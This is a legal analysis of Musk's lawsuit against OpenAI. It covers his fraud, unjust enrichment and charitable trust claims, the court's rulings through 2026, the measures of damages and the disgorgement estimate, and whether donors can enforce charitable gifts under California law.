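Musk sued again in August 2024, in federal court, and added claims of fraud and racketeering. OpenAI's lawyers wrote that only the "carcass" of the Founding Agreement was left, according to a second Fortune report (2024). By November the complaint had grown to 26 claims, but promissory estoppel, which he had claimed earlier, was not among them. Gonzalez Rogers dismissed about half the claims, including breach of an express contract and racketeering. She let the claims of implied contract, unjust enrichment, fraud, constructive fraud and breach of charitable trust proceed to the exchange of evidence.

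Implied contract and unjust enrichment are hard to claim together because California courts usually treat unjust enrichment as a quasi-contract, an obligation a judge imposes where the parties have no actual contract on the subject. Gonzalez Rogers ordered Musk to choose between the two, and on 9 October 2025 he dropped the implied contract claim.

OpenAI argued that Musk had abandoned his main claim because he had no evidence for it. He may also have had a financial reason. Contract damages would have compensated him for losing the benefit of the bargain, but the bargain he described was never going to make him any money. With unjust enrichment, he could seek recovery based on what OpenAI had gained.

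In the January 2026 order, Gonzalez Rogers described Musk's unjust enrichment claim as resting on an implied agreement whose terms OpenAI had failed to follow. Musk no longer had to prove a contract, but his account of events was still much the same.

### The January 2026 rulings

OpenAI had asked for summary judgment, which ends a claim before trial. A judge considering such a request views the evidence in the light most favourable to the other side and decides whether there is a real dispute for a jury to resolve. Gonzalez Rogers therefore found only that reasonable jurors could disagree about whether anyone had defrauded Musk.

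The fraud claim concerned assurances that Altman and Brockman gave in late 2017 and early 2018. Altman, for example, had written that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure". OpenAI argued that this expressed a feeling rather than a promise. The argument is reasonable, and Gonzalez Rogers had earlier called it a "toss-up" whether Musk had identified binding promises. But Musk had just demanded a firm commitment as a condition of further funding, which makes Altman's reply sound more like a promise. Gonzalez Rogers held that the statements could support a fraud claim, partly because a jury could read Brockman's private notes as showing an intent to deceive.

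To show justifiable reliance, a claimant must have actually relied on the statement, and it must have been reasonable to do so. OpenAI pointed out that Musk had stopped giving $5 million a quarter and had testified that he suspected in 2017 that his co-founders were swindling him. This evidence counts against reliance because someone who doesn't believe an assurance can't rely on it. Musk answered that Altman and Brockman had reassured him after he raised his doubts, and that he kept donating until September 2020.

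Gonzalez Rogers left the question to the jury, since a person can suspect a lie without knowing that he can no longer trust the speaker. Still, Musk's evidence of reliance was rather thin. After leaving the board, he paid only for office space, just under $10 million, and never resumed the larger gifts, though a donor whose doubts had gone away might have been expected to.

Constructive fraud doesn't require an intention to deceive, so it suits a plaintiff who can prove broken trust but not a lie. The plaintiff must also show a fiduciary relationship, which is difficult. Musk said that OpenAI owed him fiduciary duties because it held his gifts on a charitable trust, so his constructive fraud claim survived only because his claim for breach of that trust did. A supporter who gave only encouragement couldn't make that argument.

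OpenAI made three arguments against unjust enrichment:

- Musk had chosen to sue for fraud and other wrongs, and couldn't also seek restitution for the same conduct. Gonzalez Rogers replied that the claims rested on different facts.
- He had never expected OpenAI to pay him. She held that this requirement applies to people who seek payment for services, and Musk was complaining about his donations.
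- He had sued too late. The limit was two years, against three for fraud, but she thought a jury should decide when he discovered the problem or ought to have done.

Gonzalez Rogers dismissed the separate unjust enrichment claim against Microsoft because Musk had given Microsoft nothing directly. Other donors would face the same obstacle if they tried to recover from OpenAI's investors. Musk could still pursue Microsoft for helping OpenAI breach its duties, but he had to show that Microsoft knew about the breach.

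### Why the fraud claims never reached the jury

On 24 April 2026, three days before jury selection was due to begin, Judge Gonzalez Rogers allowed Musk to drop his claims of fraud and constructive fraud (Mekelburg and Burnson 2026, *Musk drops fraud claims against OpenAI, Altman ahead of trial*). Musk said he wanted to streamline the case and focus on the claims closest to his goal of holding OpenAI to its charitable mission.

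The fraud claims had also become less valuable to Musk. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Elon Musk drops fraud claims v. Sam Altman, OpenAI* (2026) explains that he was no longer seeking compensation for his own losses, and Gonzalez Rogers had ruled that he couldn't get punitive damages without it. He would have had to prove dishonesty and justifiable reliance for very little extra money. His own testimony about being swindled would have made it difficult to prove that his reliance was justifiable.

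That left unjust enrichment and breach of charitable trust, neither of which requires proof of reliance. The jurors would still hear what Musk believed and when, because it affected whether he had sued in time. But they didn't have to decide whether he had relied on OpenAI's founding mission, or whether a sensible person would have. For other donors, the case's only ruling on those two questions is the January decision that a jury could decide both.

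### Three ways to measure a loss

In *The Reliance Interest in Contract Damages* (1936), the American legal scholars Lon Fuller and William Perdue distinguished three things a court might protect when someone breaks a promise. Suppose a baker orders an oven, pays a $1,000 deposit and spends $300 on wiring. The seller keeps the deposit and never delivers. If the seller had delivered, she would have ended up $2,000 better off after all her costs.

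- Restitution returns what she gave the seller, which is $1,000.
- The reliance measure puts her back where she was before the promise, so she gets $1,300.
- The expectation measure puts her where she would have been if the seller had delivered. She gets $3,300, made up of her $1,300 and the $2,000 gain.

Fuller and Perdue thought restitution had the strongest claim to a court's help. If the seller takes $1,000 from the baker, she loses what he gains, so the gap between them grows by $2,000. Money she spends on wiring leaves her worse off without enriching him. Expectation damages are the hardest to justify, because they give her something she never had. Fuller and Perdue defended them largely on practical grounds. People who rely on a promise often pass up other opportunities, and those losses are hard to prove. Courts can use the value of the promised performance as a substitute measure,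 and awarding it also encourages people to rely on business agreements.

Money is a poor substitute for a founding mission, which, unlike an oven, has no market price. If OpenAI had remained a nonprofit that published its research, Musk would have owned no part of it and earned nothing from it, so his personal expectation damages would be close to zero. The benefit he said he expected was for the public, and a court could protect it only by telling OpenAI how to organise itself. Mekelburg and Burnson report that Musk did want an order restoring OpenAI as a nonprofit research organisation, along with the removal of Altman and Brockman.

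Under the reliance measure, the amount depends on which promise Musk relied on. If he relied on what the founders said in 2015, all of his roughly $38 million could count. If he relied only on the assurances of late 2017 and early 2018, the figure falls to roughly $10 million, because he had already given the rest. Even these amounts may be too high, because OpenAI was still a nonprofit lab when his quarterly gifts stopped and had probably spent much of the money as he wished. However, the research those gifts had paid for later went to the for-profit company.

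Disgorgement makes a wrongdoer hand over its gains, even if they are far larger than the claimant's loss. The usual justification is that nobody should profit from a wrong. Disgorgement goes well beyond returning a gift and accounts for nearly all the money at stake in Musk's case. The last row below uses estimates by his damages expert, the financial economist C. Paul Wazzan.

| Measure | Claims that usually lead to it | Amount in Musk's case |
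|---|---|---|
| Restitution of the gifts | Unjust enrichment | About $38 million |
| Reliance | Promissory estoppel, promissory fraud, constructive fraud | About $38 million at most, or roughly $10 million for the later assurances |
| Expectation | Implied contract, sometimes promissory estoppel | Close to nothing for Musk himself; possibly an order about OpenAI's structure |
| Disgorgement | Breach of trust or fiduciary duty, and unjust enrichment through deliberate wrongdoing | $78.8 billion to $134.5 billion |

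### From $38 million to $134 billion

Musk filed the estimate the day after the January 2026 order. It was $65.5 billion to $109.43 billion from OpenAI and $13.3 billion to $25.06 billion from Microsoft, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *The Trial of the Century* (2026). The combined maximum, $134.49 billion, is about 3,500 times what he gave.

Wazzan worked in three steps, which Darrow's *Looking Past Valuation Headlines* sets out. He took the value of OpenAI's business, worked out how much of it belonged to the nonprofit, and attributed 50 to 75 percent of the nonprofit's share to Musk. Drew, in *What OpenAI Could Owe Elon Musk; An xAI Hiring Spree*, gives the starting valuation as $500 billion. With a nonprofit stake of 26.2 percent, a percentage that also appears in Wazzan's Microsoft calculation, the low estimate is easy to reproduce:

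$500 billion × 0.262 × 0.50 = $65.5 billion

The same inputs with 75 percent give $98.25 billion, so the high estimate of $109.43 billion must be based on a higher value for the nonprofit's stake, about $146 billion.

The result depends almost entirely on the last step, the range of 50 to 75 percent. Wazzan based that range on four factors: Musk's share of donations before he left in 2018, the stake that a 2017 proposal would have given him in a for-profit company, his stake in his own AI company, xAI, and his non-financial help, such as recruiting.

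OpenAI's *Defendants' Reply in Support of Motion to Exclude* (2026) disputes each part of this analysis. It says the founders never agreed on the 2017 proposal, which assumed that Musk would invest $100 million in a company they never set up. It also says Wazzan used Musk's stake in xAI but left out his smaller stakes in other companies. According to the reply, Wazzan couldn't say how much of the range came from money and how much from other help, and he credited Musk with recruiting the researcher Durk Kingma but didn't know who Kingma was. Nor had he worked out what Altman, Brockman, Sutskever or the other donors contributed, testifying that "the other guys would reside in the piece that's left over."

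Gonzalez Rogers let him testify anyway. She wrote in *Pretrial Order No. 2* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) that the issue was whether his method was unreliable, not whether she agreed with him. She reasoned that he had explained his four factors, that start-ups are hard to value, and that OpenAI could put its criticisms to the jury. She also accepted that a damages expert may assume the defendants did wrong and then calculate what they gained.

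OpenAI's criticisms still give good reason to doubt the number. OpenAI reported about $133.2 million in donations from 2016 to 2020, and Musk gave $38 million of that, or about 29 percent. Applying that share to a nonprofit stake worth $131 billion gives about $37 billion, a little over half of Wazzan's low estimate. Even this is generous, because it credits the whole value of the stake to donors and none to the staff who built the products or the investors who paid for the computing. Early money may well have been worth more than later money, as Wazzan argued, but OpenAI says he cited no evidence for this.

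In a passage quoted by Firstpost, Musk defended the size of the claim by comparing himself to an early investor in a start-up, whose gains can be many times the original investment. The comparison doesn't help him much, because an investor gets shares in return for taking a risk. Musk got none, and in 2019 he asked Altman to make clear that he had no financial interest in the for-profit company. A better comparison would be a trustee who bets the trust's money and wins. The trustee has to hand over the winnings, however small the original sum, but they go to the trust rather than to a donor like Musk.

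### Paying the charity

OpenAI made the same point. The nonprofit was also a defendant, and its lawyers said Musk was trying to turn charitable gifts into an equity stake and raid the charity's assets to cash it out. Musk had also told the court that he had no right to get his donations back, which was hard to reconcile with a personal award of up to $109 billion from OpenAI.

In April 2026 Musk changed his request so that the money he sought would go to OpenAI's charitable arm, and none to himself, xAI or any fund he controlled. MLex's *Musk pledges no direct financial benefit in US OpenAI case* (2026) reports that he was answering Gonzalez Rogers's concern that he would use the trial to enrich himself. The change also suited his remaining claims, since a breach of charitable trust is mainly a wrong to the charity's purpose, and it matched the pledge in his first complaint to give any damages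 away. Swift's *Musk, OpenAI battle over remedy claims in forthcoming US trial* (2026) reports OpenAI's objection that he was upending everyone's expectations two weeks before trial.

The new request made more moral sense than the old one, but it left little rationale for Wazzan's figures. He had calculated Musk's share of the nonprofit's stake in the business. If the money was going to the nonprofit, Musk's share no longer mattered, and the nonprofit already owned the stake. A better calculation would have started with what others had taken from the charity, such as shares that investors and insiders received too cheaply.

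The Foundation would also have paid for part of its own award, because it owns 26 percent of OpenAI's for-profit company. If the company had paid the Foundation $109 billion and lost that much in value, the Foundation's stake would have fallen by about $28 billion, leaving it some $81 billion better off. Money from Microsoft would not have reduced the value of that stake.

Gonzalez Rogers never had to decide any of this. The Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reports that Wazzan had been testifying about remedies for an hour when the jury returned its verdict.

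## When a donation becomes a charitable trust, and whether the donor can enforce it

Musk's most important claim at trial was breach of charitable trust. A charitable trust is a legal duty to use given property for a stated charitable purpose, and the settlor is the person whose gift creates it. Musk claimed his donations had created such a trust and that OpenAI breached it by becoming a closed-source business run for profit. To win, he had to show that the trust existed and that he could enforce it himself instead of leaving enforcement to a state attorney general.

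A donor who sues for breach of trust doesn't have to prove a contract, a lie or reliance, but if she wins, the benefit normally goes to the charitable purpose, not to her.

### Intention, property and purpose

To decide whether a donation created a charitable trust, California courts look for a settlor who showed an intention to create one, property for the trust to cover, and a charitable purpose. The settlor doesn't have to use the word "trust". Justice Vogel (2005), in *L.B. Research & Education Foundation v. UCLA Foundation*, explains that a donor can create a trust with words that sound like a condition.

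Most of the difficulty is in working out the donor's intention, because a donor who names a purpose can mean different things by it. Suppose she gives a hospital $1 million and mentions cancer research, and the hospital spends the money on a new maternity ward.

| What the donor meant | What the hospital had to do | What follows from the maternity ward |
|---|---|---|
| An outright gift; cancer research is just why she admires the hospital | Use the money for the hospital's general charitable purposes | Nothing |
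| A gift in trust for cancer research | Use the money for cancer research | A court can make the hospital restore the money to that purpose |
| A gift on condition that the hospital uses it for cancer research | Meet the condition or lose the money | The money goes back to her, or to someone else she named |

When a court can't tell whether a donor meant a trust or a condition, it generally chooses the trust. It does so because losing the gift would be harsh on the charity, and because most donors would rather see the public benefit than get their money back. This preference for trusts over conditions doesn't help a court decide between a trust and an outright gift, which was the choice in Musk's case.

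Money can be trust property, and a trust normally extends to whatever the money buys. Research that Musk's gifts paid for could therefore be trust property, though it would be hard to say how much of OpenAI's technology that covers. When OpenAI asked for summary judgment, it disputed only Musk's standing and the purpose of the trust.

### Why a gift for general purposes creates no separate trust

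Courts often take their trust law from the Restatements, summaries of American case law written by the American Law Institute, a group of judges, lawyers and scholars. Under the Third Restatement of Trusts, which Gonzalez Rogers followed in the January 2026 order, a gift to a charity creates a trust if it is for a specific purpose, such as medical research, but not if it is for the charity's "general purposes."

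The distinction makes sense because a charity must already use all its assets for the purposes it was set up to serve. A donor who gives for those purposes generally adds nothing to its duties. If she names one of those purposes, she limits the charity's choice among them, at least for her money.

OpenAI argued that Musk had given for its general purposes, in line with its mission. Even if that was right, OpenAI would still have had to use his money to develop AI for the public's benefit. In *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians & Surgeons* (1964), the California Supreme Court held that a charity must use its assets for the purposes for which it received them, and may not use them to serve the public in some other way. The dispute over the purposes of Musk's gift was therefore largely about who could sue. Without a separate trust, there would have been no settlor, and enforcement would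 have been mainly a matter for the attorneys general.

Some scholars doubt that naming a purpose is enough to make a trust. In a passage quoted in TaxProf Blog's *Brody on The Conundrum of Charitable-Donor Standing* (2007), the law professor Evelyn Brody writes that charitable trust law, read strictly, covers a restricted gift (a donation for a specific purpose) only if the donor set up a trust. Brody thinks courts have become so confused about which law governs such gifts that the existing categories aren't working.

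General and specific gifts are hardest to tell apart when the donor's purpose is the charity's own mission. OpenAI's argument implied that Musk had to add something to the mission to create a trust. Gonzalez Rogers rejected this, reasoning that a gift to a research hospital for medical research creates a trust even though the hospital already does such research. She applied the same reasoning to Musk's alleged condition that OpenAI remain a nonprofit, open-source organisation.

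The comparison only partly works. A research hospital also treats patients and trains doctors, so a donor who specifies research has chosen among its activities. In 2016 OpenAI did little besides AI research, and Musk's terms didn't rule out anything it was then doing, so they could matter only if OpenAI changed. A requirement that a lab open-source its work is still fairly easy to see as a restriction on what a gift pays for, since a lab can publish some of its work and keep the rest secret. But a requirement to remain a nonprofit concerns the kind of organisation that receives the gift, and any donor to a charity could say she assumed it would stay one. If that assumption were enough to restrict a gift, hardly any gifts would be general. Gonzalez Rogers avoided that result by requiring Musk to prove at trial that he had attached the terms.

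Musk also argued that the rule on general gifts applies only to donors from the public, not to a charity's founders. Judge Gonzalez Rogers called this argument "novel, and unsupported" but didn't decide whether it was correct.

### What Musk gave, and on what terms

Musk gave OpenAI roughly $38 million. Of that, $12.7 million paid for its offices between September 2016 and September 2020, and most of the rest came in quarterly payments of $5 million in 2016 and 2017.

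Musk's donations all reached OpenAI through other organizations. At first he gave through YC.org, as OpenAI had told him to. YC.org was OpenAI's fiscal sponsor, an existing charity that accepts donations for a new one while the new one waits for its tax exemption. Later he used donor-advised funds at Vanguard and Fidelity. Someone who pays into such a fund gets an immediate tax deduction and can later advise the fund on which charities to support. The fund owns the money and can ignore the advice, although neither side found an instance of a fund ignoring Musk's.

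Musk said in his deposition that he had donated on the terms that OpenAI would be open source and would remain a nonprofit. Courthouse News reported that he told the jury Altman had reassured him on both points, in conversation and in writing. But he had no gift agreement, and his written evidence was mainly emails.

Judge Gonzalez Rogers reviewed Musk's early communications about OpenAI in the *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025). In June 2015, Musk agreed to Altman's plan for a nonprofit. In February 2016, he worried about losing to DeepMind, Google's AI lab, and told Altman to do "whatever it takes" to hire the best people. In March, he answered "Sounds good" to Brockman's description of OpenAI's altruistic aims. In April, he wrote that the founders had created OpenAI so that no one company or person would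 control AI.

These emails show what Musk hoped OpenAI would do, but he doesn't make his money conditional on anything in them. The first email in which he does is from September 2017, when he told the others to "continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit" or do something on their own, and said he would stop funding them until they committed to staying. By then he had given most of the $38 million, and a donor can't normally attach terms to an outright gift after making it. The email is much better evidence of a condition on the rent he paid afterwards, but it mentions only nonprofit status, not open source.

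The rent causes a further difficulty because OpenAI could say that Musk gave the money for office space and that it spent it exactly as he asked. Musk could reply that he was paying to house a nonprofit lab. He probably did have that in mind, but his claim depends heavily on terms that nobody wrote down.

### The March 2025 ruling and the January 2026 order

Musk had asked for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that would have stopped OpenAI's conversion while the case continued. To get one, he had to show that he was likely to win, that he was likely to suffer harm that a later judgment couldn't repair, and that the balance of fairness and the public interest favoured him.

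In the March 2025 order, Gonzalez Rogers refused Musk a preliminary injunction. She thought the emails "highly suggestive", and she rejected OpenAI's argument that there was no evidence it had sought his donations on these terms. But there was also evidence that Musk had himself considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit, which counts against his claim that nonprofit status was a term of his gifts. She concluded that it was a "toss-up" whether he would prove a trust.

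If there was a trust, she thought the other parts of the test favoured Musk. Altman and Brockman had promised not to use OpenAI to enrich themselves, so she did not think it unfair to make them wait. She also agreed that the public suffers "significant and irreparable harm" when its money pays for a nonprofit's conversion into a for-profit. She offered him an early trial on this claim.

The ruling partly favored each side. The Stanford law professor Joseph Grundfest took it to mean that "there might well be a charitable trust" but that the judge needed more evidence, according to NBC Bay Area's *Musk loses injunction bid in OpenAI lawsuit but still wins big* (2025). The journalist Garrison Lovely reported in *What the Headlines Miss About the Latest Decision* that Michael Dorff, who directs a business law institute at UCLA, considered it "a big win for Musk". In a footnote, Gonzalez Rogers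 found that Musk had standing as a settlor for the purposes of that motion, though it remained uncertain whether a trust existed. Lovely was therefore mistaken in writing that she was unsure whether Musk had standing.

Ten months later the judge sent the claim to trial on much the same evidence. The January 2026 order adds some context that helps Musk, including that he insisted during the 2017 talks that OpenAI remain a "philanthropic endeavor", though he also suggested attaching it to Tesla, his car company, which would be its "cash cow". But the outcome changed mainly because Musk now had to show only that a reasonable jury could find for him, whereas in March 2025 he had to show that he would probably win. The judge could therefore consider the claim a toss-up both times and still send it to trial. No court has decided whether Musk's gifts created a trust, because the jury found that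 he had sued too late and did not reach that question.

### Who can sue to enforce a charitable trust

A private trust has named beneficiaries who can sue if the trustee cheats them. A charitable trust benefits the public, or a large part of it, and courts have long worried about letting everybody sue. So under the traditional rule, the attorney general enforces charitable trusts on the public's behalf, and donors have no more right to sue than anyone else.

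Traynor made an exception to that rule in a case that has much in common with OpenAI's. The College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons had trained osteopaths since 1914 and had raised money on the understanding that it would continue to. In 1961 most of its trustees decided to turn it into an ordinary medical school. Three trustees sued the other 23. The attorney general sided with the majority, arguing that the change wouldn't harm the public.

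Traynor held that the three could sue, and that the attorney general had applied the wrong test. The majority had also pointed to the college's articles, which allowed it to teach "all branches of learning" about health. Traynor replied that if the college's purpose was to train osteopaths, it could teach other medicine only so far as this helped to train them. Similarly, one could argue that a nonprofit lab may set up a company only so far as the company helps the lab do what it was founded to do.

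*Holt* is often useful to donors, but the plaintiffs were trustees. Traynor mentioned donors only in passing, as people with an interest in how a charity uses their gifts. Justice McComb dissented even from the holding that the trustees could sue. He thought the legislature had left enforcement to the attorney general alone, and that a minority of a board shouldn't be able to take the majority to court. The California Supreme Court has since gone further than *Holt*. In *Turner v. Victoria*, it unanimously held that a director who sues over a breach of charitable trust can continue the case after the other directors remove her, as the law firm Horvitz & Levy (2023) explains.

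The main California case on whether a donor can sue is *L.B. Research*. In 2000 a foundation gave $1 million for a professorship in heart and chest surgery at UCLA. The signed agreement set out who could hold the post, required yearly reports, and moved the money to the University of California's medical school in San Francisco if UCLA broke the terms. The foundation later claimed that UCLA had appointed someone who didn't qualify. UCLA argued that the gift was a charitable trust, so only the attorney general could sue.

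Vogel held that the foundation could sue because it had made a conditional gift under a contract. She added that she would have reached the same result if the gift had created a trust. Gonzalez Rogers relied on that remark as support for Musk, and it does support him, but less strongly than a decision about a trust would. Musk also had no signed agreement, no right to reports, and no second charity waiting to receive his money.

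He got more help from the Restatements. The Second Restatement, from 1959, expressly denied standing to a settlor who had no special interest in the trust. The Third, in a section published in 2012, includes settlors among those who can sue and explains that a settlor has a special interest in seeing the trust carry out its purpose. OpenAI argued that California courts had never adopted this change. In the January 2026 order, Gonzalez Rogers replied that California courts had adopted the Second Restatement and now routinely looked to the Third for updates. She added that OpenAI had cited no case requiring the courts to adopt it one provision at a time.

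Her prediction is reasonable, but she is a federal judge applying state law, and California's courts are free to disagree with her. Of the California decisions she cites on donors, *L.B. Research* comes closest to settling the point, but it discusses trusts only as an alternative.

The judge also found that Musk had standing under section 5142 of California's Corporations Code, which covers breaches of a charitable trust. OpenAI argued that, as a Delaware corporation, it wasn't subject to the section. She held that it was, because OpenAI had built up its charitable assets in California, operated there and allegedly breached its duties there.

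A donor's chances still depend heavily on the state. In 2001, in *Smithers v. St. Luke's-Roosevelt Hospital Center*, New York's intermediate appeals court allowed a donor's widow to enforce the terms of a gift to a hospital. The court concluded that donors have standing "to enforce the terms of their own gifts" (quoted in Alexander, *Donor Enforcement of Charitable Gift Restrictions*). The dissent insisted on the old rule, citing a Connecticut case in which the court had surveyed the law across the country and found that donors had no right to sue at common law.

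Two model laws that can apply to the same gift may conflict on whether the donor can enforce it. *Fiduciary litigators beware* explains that the Uniform Trust Code gives the settlor of a charitable trust standing to enforce it, while some readers think a second uniform act, which covers funds held by charities, takes that standing away.

### Whether donor-advised funds cut the donor off

OpenAI also argued that Musk lacked standing because the money it received had belonged to YC.org, Vanguard and Fidelity, not to him. Musk had given them the money and signed agreements accepting that he no longer owned or controlled it. In return, he could take an immediate tax deduction.

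OpenAI relied on *Pinkert v. Schwab Charitable Fund*, a 2022 decision of the federal appeals court that covers California. A donor had sued his donor-advised fund for charging excessive fees. He lost because the fees hadn't interfered with his right to advise the fund on its grants. Gonzalez Rogers thought Musk's case was different because Musk was suing the charity that received the money, not the fund, and his claim depended on the right to advise, which he had kept and used. The trial judge in *Pinkert* had also said that the case, unlike *L.B. Research*, didn't involve a gift with restrictions.

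Her main reason was that many people now give through intermediaries, and if they lost standing by doing so, a large number of charitable trusts would lose a potential enforcer. That is a good practical reason for wanting Musk to have standing, but it leaves unclear who the settlor was. A settlor is normally the person who puts their own property into a trust, and Fidelity owned the money when it made a grant to OpenAI. In substance the gift was Musk's, and everyone involved treated it that way. Donors who want to be safe should still have the fund put their terms in writing when it sends the money.

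### When the charity asked for the money

Another California rule could spare donors much of this argument. Under *Business and Professions Code section 17510.8*, which dates from 1992, a charity that accepts contributions "establishes a charitable trust" and must use them for "the declared charitable purposes for which they are sought". The section also creates a fiduciary relationship between the charity and anyone it asks for money.

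Under the ordinary test, a court looks for the donor's intention, which most donors never write down, but section 17510.8 lets it look at what the charity declared when it asked for the money. A lab that raises money by announcing that it will be free of any need for financial return has made that declaration, whether or not the donor repeated it. The rule protects people who took a founding mission seriously, without requiring them to prove that they relied on it.

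Musk tried to use the statute during the trial. MLex's *Musk, OpenAI file trial briefs on key charitable trust dispute* (2026) summarises the briefs both sides filed on 30 April 2026 about whether OpenAI and Altman had solicited his money. Musk argued that their requests fell "squarely within the scope of the statute" and that the law let him protect his own rights. OpenAI answered that the argument had "no legal or factual basis" and that the jury shouldn't hear it.

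The wording of section 17510.8 favours Musk because it covers charities that accept contributions, with no exception for large donors or founders. The purpose of the law favours OpenAI somewhat more. The California Legislature wrote in *CA Bus & Prof Code Section 17510* that it was worried about appeals to the public in which little of the money reached a charity, and the definitions in its *CA Bus & Prof Code Section 17510.2* refer to contributions "solicited from the public". Musk was OpenAI's co-chair, and the 2015 announcement used his name to attract other people. Calling him a member of the public whom OpenAI solicited is a bit strange, although Altman and Brockman may well have asked him for money.

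Even if the section applied, Musk would have had to show what purposes OpenAI had declared. The early documents support his case fairly well on private gain, but less well on open source, because the certificate of incorporation is hedged on that point.

### Whether donors should be able to sue

Geeta Kohli Tewari, a business law professor at Delaware Law School, thinks a donor needs a binding contract to stop a nonprofit from converting. In *Why Elon Musk may yet prevail*, Meyer (2025) reports that she compares the donor to a parent, who can't control whether a grown child goes into social justice or investment banking. She overstates what California law requires, since a donor can create a trust there without a contract. But she has a serious point about control, because a charity's directors have to respond to circumstances that donors didn't foresee, and they can't do it well if each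 donor has a veto. A written agreement at least lets directors see what they are agreeing to before they take the money.

Lawsuits can also waste a charity's money and time. *A Charitable Catch-22*, an article on standing in California, describes a conflict between making charities use gifts as intended and protecting them from harassing suits by "any minor donor". Musk's case shows that a large donor can be a problem too. He owned a competing AI company, and in February 2025, during the lawsuit, he led a group that offered $97.375 billion for OpenAI's assets. Gonzalez Rogers noted that the offer undermined his claim that a transfer would do irreparable harm. A court has reason to consider a competitor's motives for suing, even if he may be right about the law.

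On the other side, attorneys general have limited staff and many other duties, and often don't know what is happening inside a charity. Edward Halbach's *Standing To Enforce Trusts* (2008) adds that they face political pressure. Halbach, a law professor, led the drafting of the Third Restatement, so he contributed to the change that later helped Musk. He cites a study that found the attorney general's intervention in the trust that controls the chocolate maker Hershey had been "counterproductive". In *Holt*, the attorney general knew about the change and approved it for the wrong reason. The case for donor enforcement is weaker where attorneys general do act, as those of California and Delaware eventually did with OpenAI.

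Nancy McLaughlin (2025), in *Donor Standing to Enforce Charitable Gifts in the 21st Century*, finds no flood of vexatious suits in states that have allowed donors to sue for years. This is probably the best evidence on whether donors would use the right to harass charities, because it concerns what donors have actually done with it. Suing a charity is expensive, and a donor who wins usually gets nothing for herself, so it isn't surprising that few sue. McLaughlin wants a uniform law for all charitable gifts, because a donor's right to sue can currently depend on arbitrary details of how she gave.

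Musk testified that if it is acceptable to loot a charity, "charitable giving in America will be destroyed". Philanthropy Roundtable, which campaigns for donors' wishes and has promoted a model bill that would let donors sue, quotes him sympathetically in *Musk Lawsuit Raised Key Questions Impacting the Future of Philanthropy*. But his prediction is hard to believe, because Americans gave generously for generations when hardly any donor could go to court. It is more likely that people making very large gifts will insist on written terms, which would not be a bad result.

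The better proposals give donors a limited right to sue. In *From the Dead Hand to the Living Dead*, Brody (2007) describes a scheme she was drafting for the American Law Institute. Donors could sue only within a time limit and would have to notify the attorney general, and courts could grant only remedies that protected the charity. Halbach would let a settlor sue only to enforce the restriction on the gift, not to challenge how the charity is run from day to day.

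Limits like these answer most of the objections, but Musk asked for more than they allow. Halbach's limits would have allowed an order to keep his gifts to their alleged purpose. They would not have allowed a personal award of up to $109 billion from OpenAI, which he sought until April 2026, or the removal of Altman and Brockman, at least without much more proof that the gifts couldn't be safe while the two men stayed.

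### What small donors could claim

Halbach also thinks that when many people fund a trust, only those who gave a large share of the total should count as settlors. Musk, who gave roughly 29 percent of OpenAI's early donations, would easily qualify, while someone who gave $200 would not.

She also couldn't sue as one of the people OpenAI was meant to benefit. In *Hooker v. Edes Home* (1990), which Halbach discusses, a court in Washington, DC let several elderly widows challenge the closure of a home founded for widows in Georgetown. The widows belonged to a small, distinct group, and the closure threatened the whole group. OpenAI is meant to benefit all of humanity, and an interest that everyone shares doesn't give any individual the right to sue.

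Ordinary donors have had little success in other states. A Connecticut trial court dismissed a suit by alumni donors, students and an heir of the original settlor in *Russell v. Yale University*, which is included in CALI's law school casebook *Supervision/Enforcement of Charitable Trusts*.

In California, a small donor's best argument is section 17510.8, which was written for people like her who answer a public appeal and have no chance to negotiate. Adler & Colvin, a law firm that advises nonprofits, says the charity has a fiduciary relationship with anyone it asks for a contribution, whatever the amount. If OpenAI promised open research for the public's benefit in its appeal, it had a duty to her to use her $200 for that. But section 17510.8 doesn't expressly give donors a right to sue, and a judge worried about harassing lawsuits could easily decide that it leaves enforcement to the attorney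 general.

She could also ask the attorney general for permission to sue in the state's name, as a "relator". Asking costs nothing, but the attorney general can refuse, take over the case or end it. Musk and Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director who sued with him, asked California's attorney general for relator status and had received no answer by March 2025. For most small donors, the realistic option is to send the attorney general a complaint with a copy of the fundraising appeal they answered.

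## The Musk v. OpenAI trial: evidence of reliance and the time limit

Musk no longer had to prove reliance when he went to trial, but the record contains a good deal of evidence about it, most of it in the January 2026 order. The documents cover the three years from an ultimatum he sent his co-founders in September 2017 to his last payment.

### The exchange of September 2017

By September 2017 the founders' talks about raising more money had become an argument over control. On 20 September Musk ended the talks with his ultimatum. He wrote that until the others made "a firm commitment to stay", he was a fool providing "free funding for you to create a startup".

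Altman answered the next day that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. He also told Shivon Zilis, who worked for Musk and sat on OpenAI's board, that he was happy to keep the nonprofit and continue supporting it. Brockman wrote to her that he would "like to continue with the non-profit structure". In November he and Sutskever showed Musk ways to raise more in donations. As late as January 2018, Brockman told Musk that OpenAI would do its best to remain a nonprofit, because its "biggest tool is the moral high ground".

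Musk argued that he had made his funding conditional on a commitment and that the others had made that commitment. Their exchange is the closest match in the record to Scanlon's Principle F, because Musk had said what he wanted to be sure of, and Altman and Brockman replied in a way plainly meant to satisfy him.

OpenAI argues that these statements expressed feelings, not promises. This argument is more convincing about the distant future than about the months just ahead. Nobody wrote that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit permanently, and a person can be sincerely enthusiastic about a structure and give it up years later. But Musk had asked what the others were planning, and he was entitled to an honest answer.

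### Brockman's private notes

Brockman kept notes on his computer, which Musk's lawyers called a diary. In September 2017 he wrote that the talks were "the only chance we have to get out from Elon" and asked, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He thought accepting Musk's terms would ruin both the founders' freedom to choose and "the economics".

On 6 November Brockman and Sutskever met Musk. Brockman recorded that they had told him they wanted to get more results in the nonprofit and raise funds there. He also recorded what he and Sutskever had concluded: "we truly want the b-corp", meaning a for-profit company with a public purpose. He went on:

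- "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit"
- "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie"
- "his story will correctly be that we weren't honest with him in the end"

Musk's lawyers treated these lines as close to a confession. The lines can also be read more innocently, as Brockman warning himself not to give an assurance that might turn out false. OpenAI didn't announce a for-profit company for another sixteen months. Brockman alone wrote the notes, so they are weak evidence of what Altman intended when he wrote to Musk in September.

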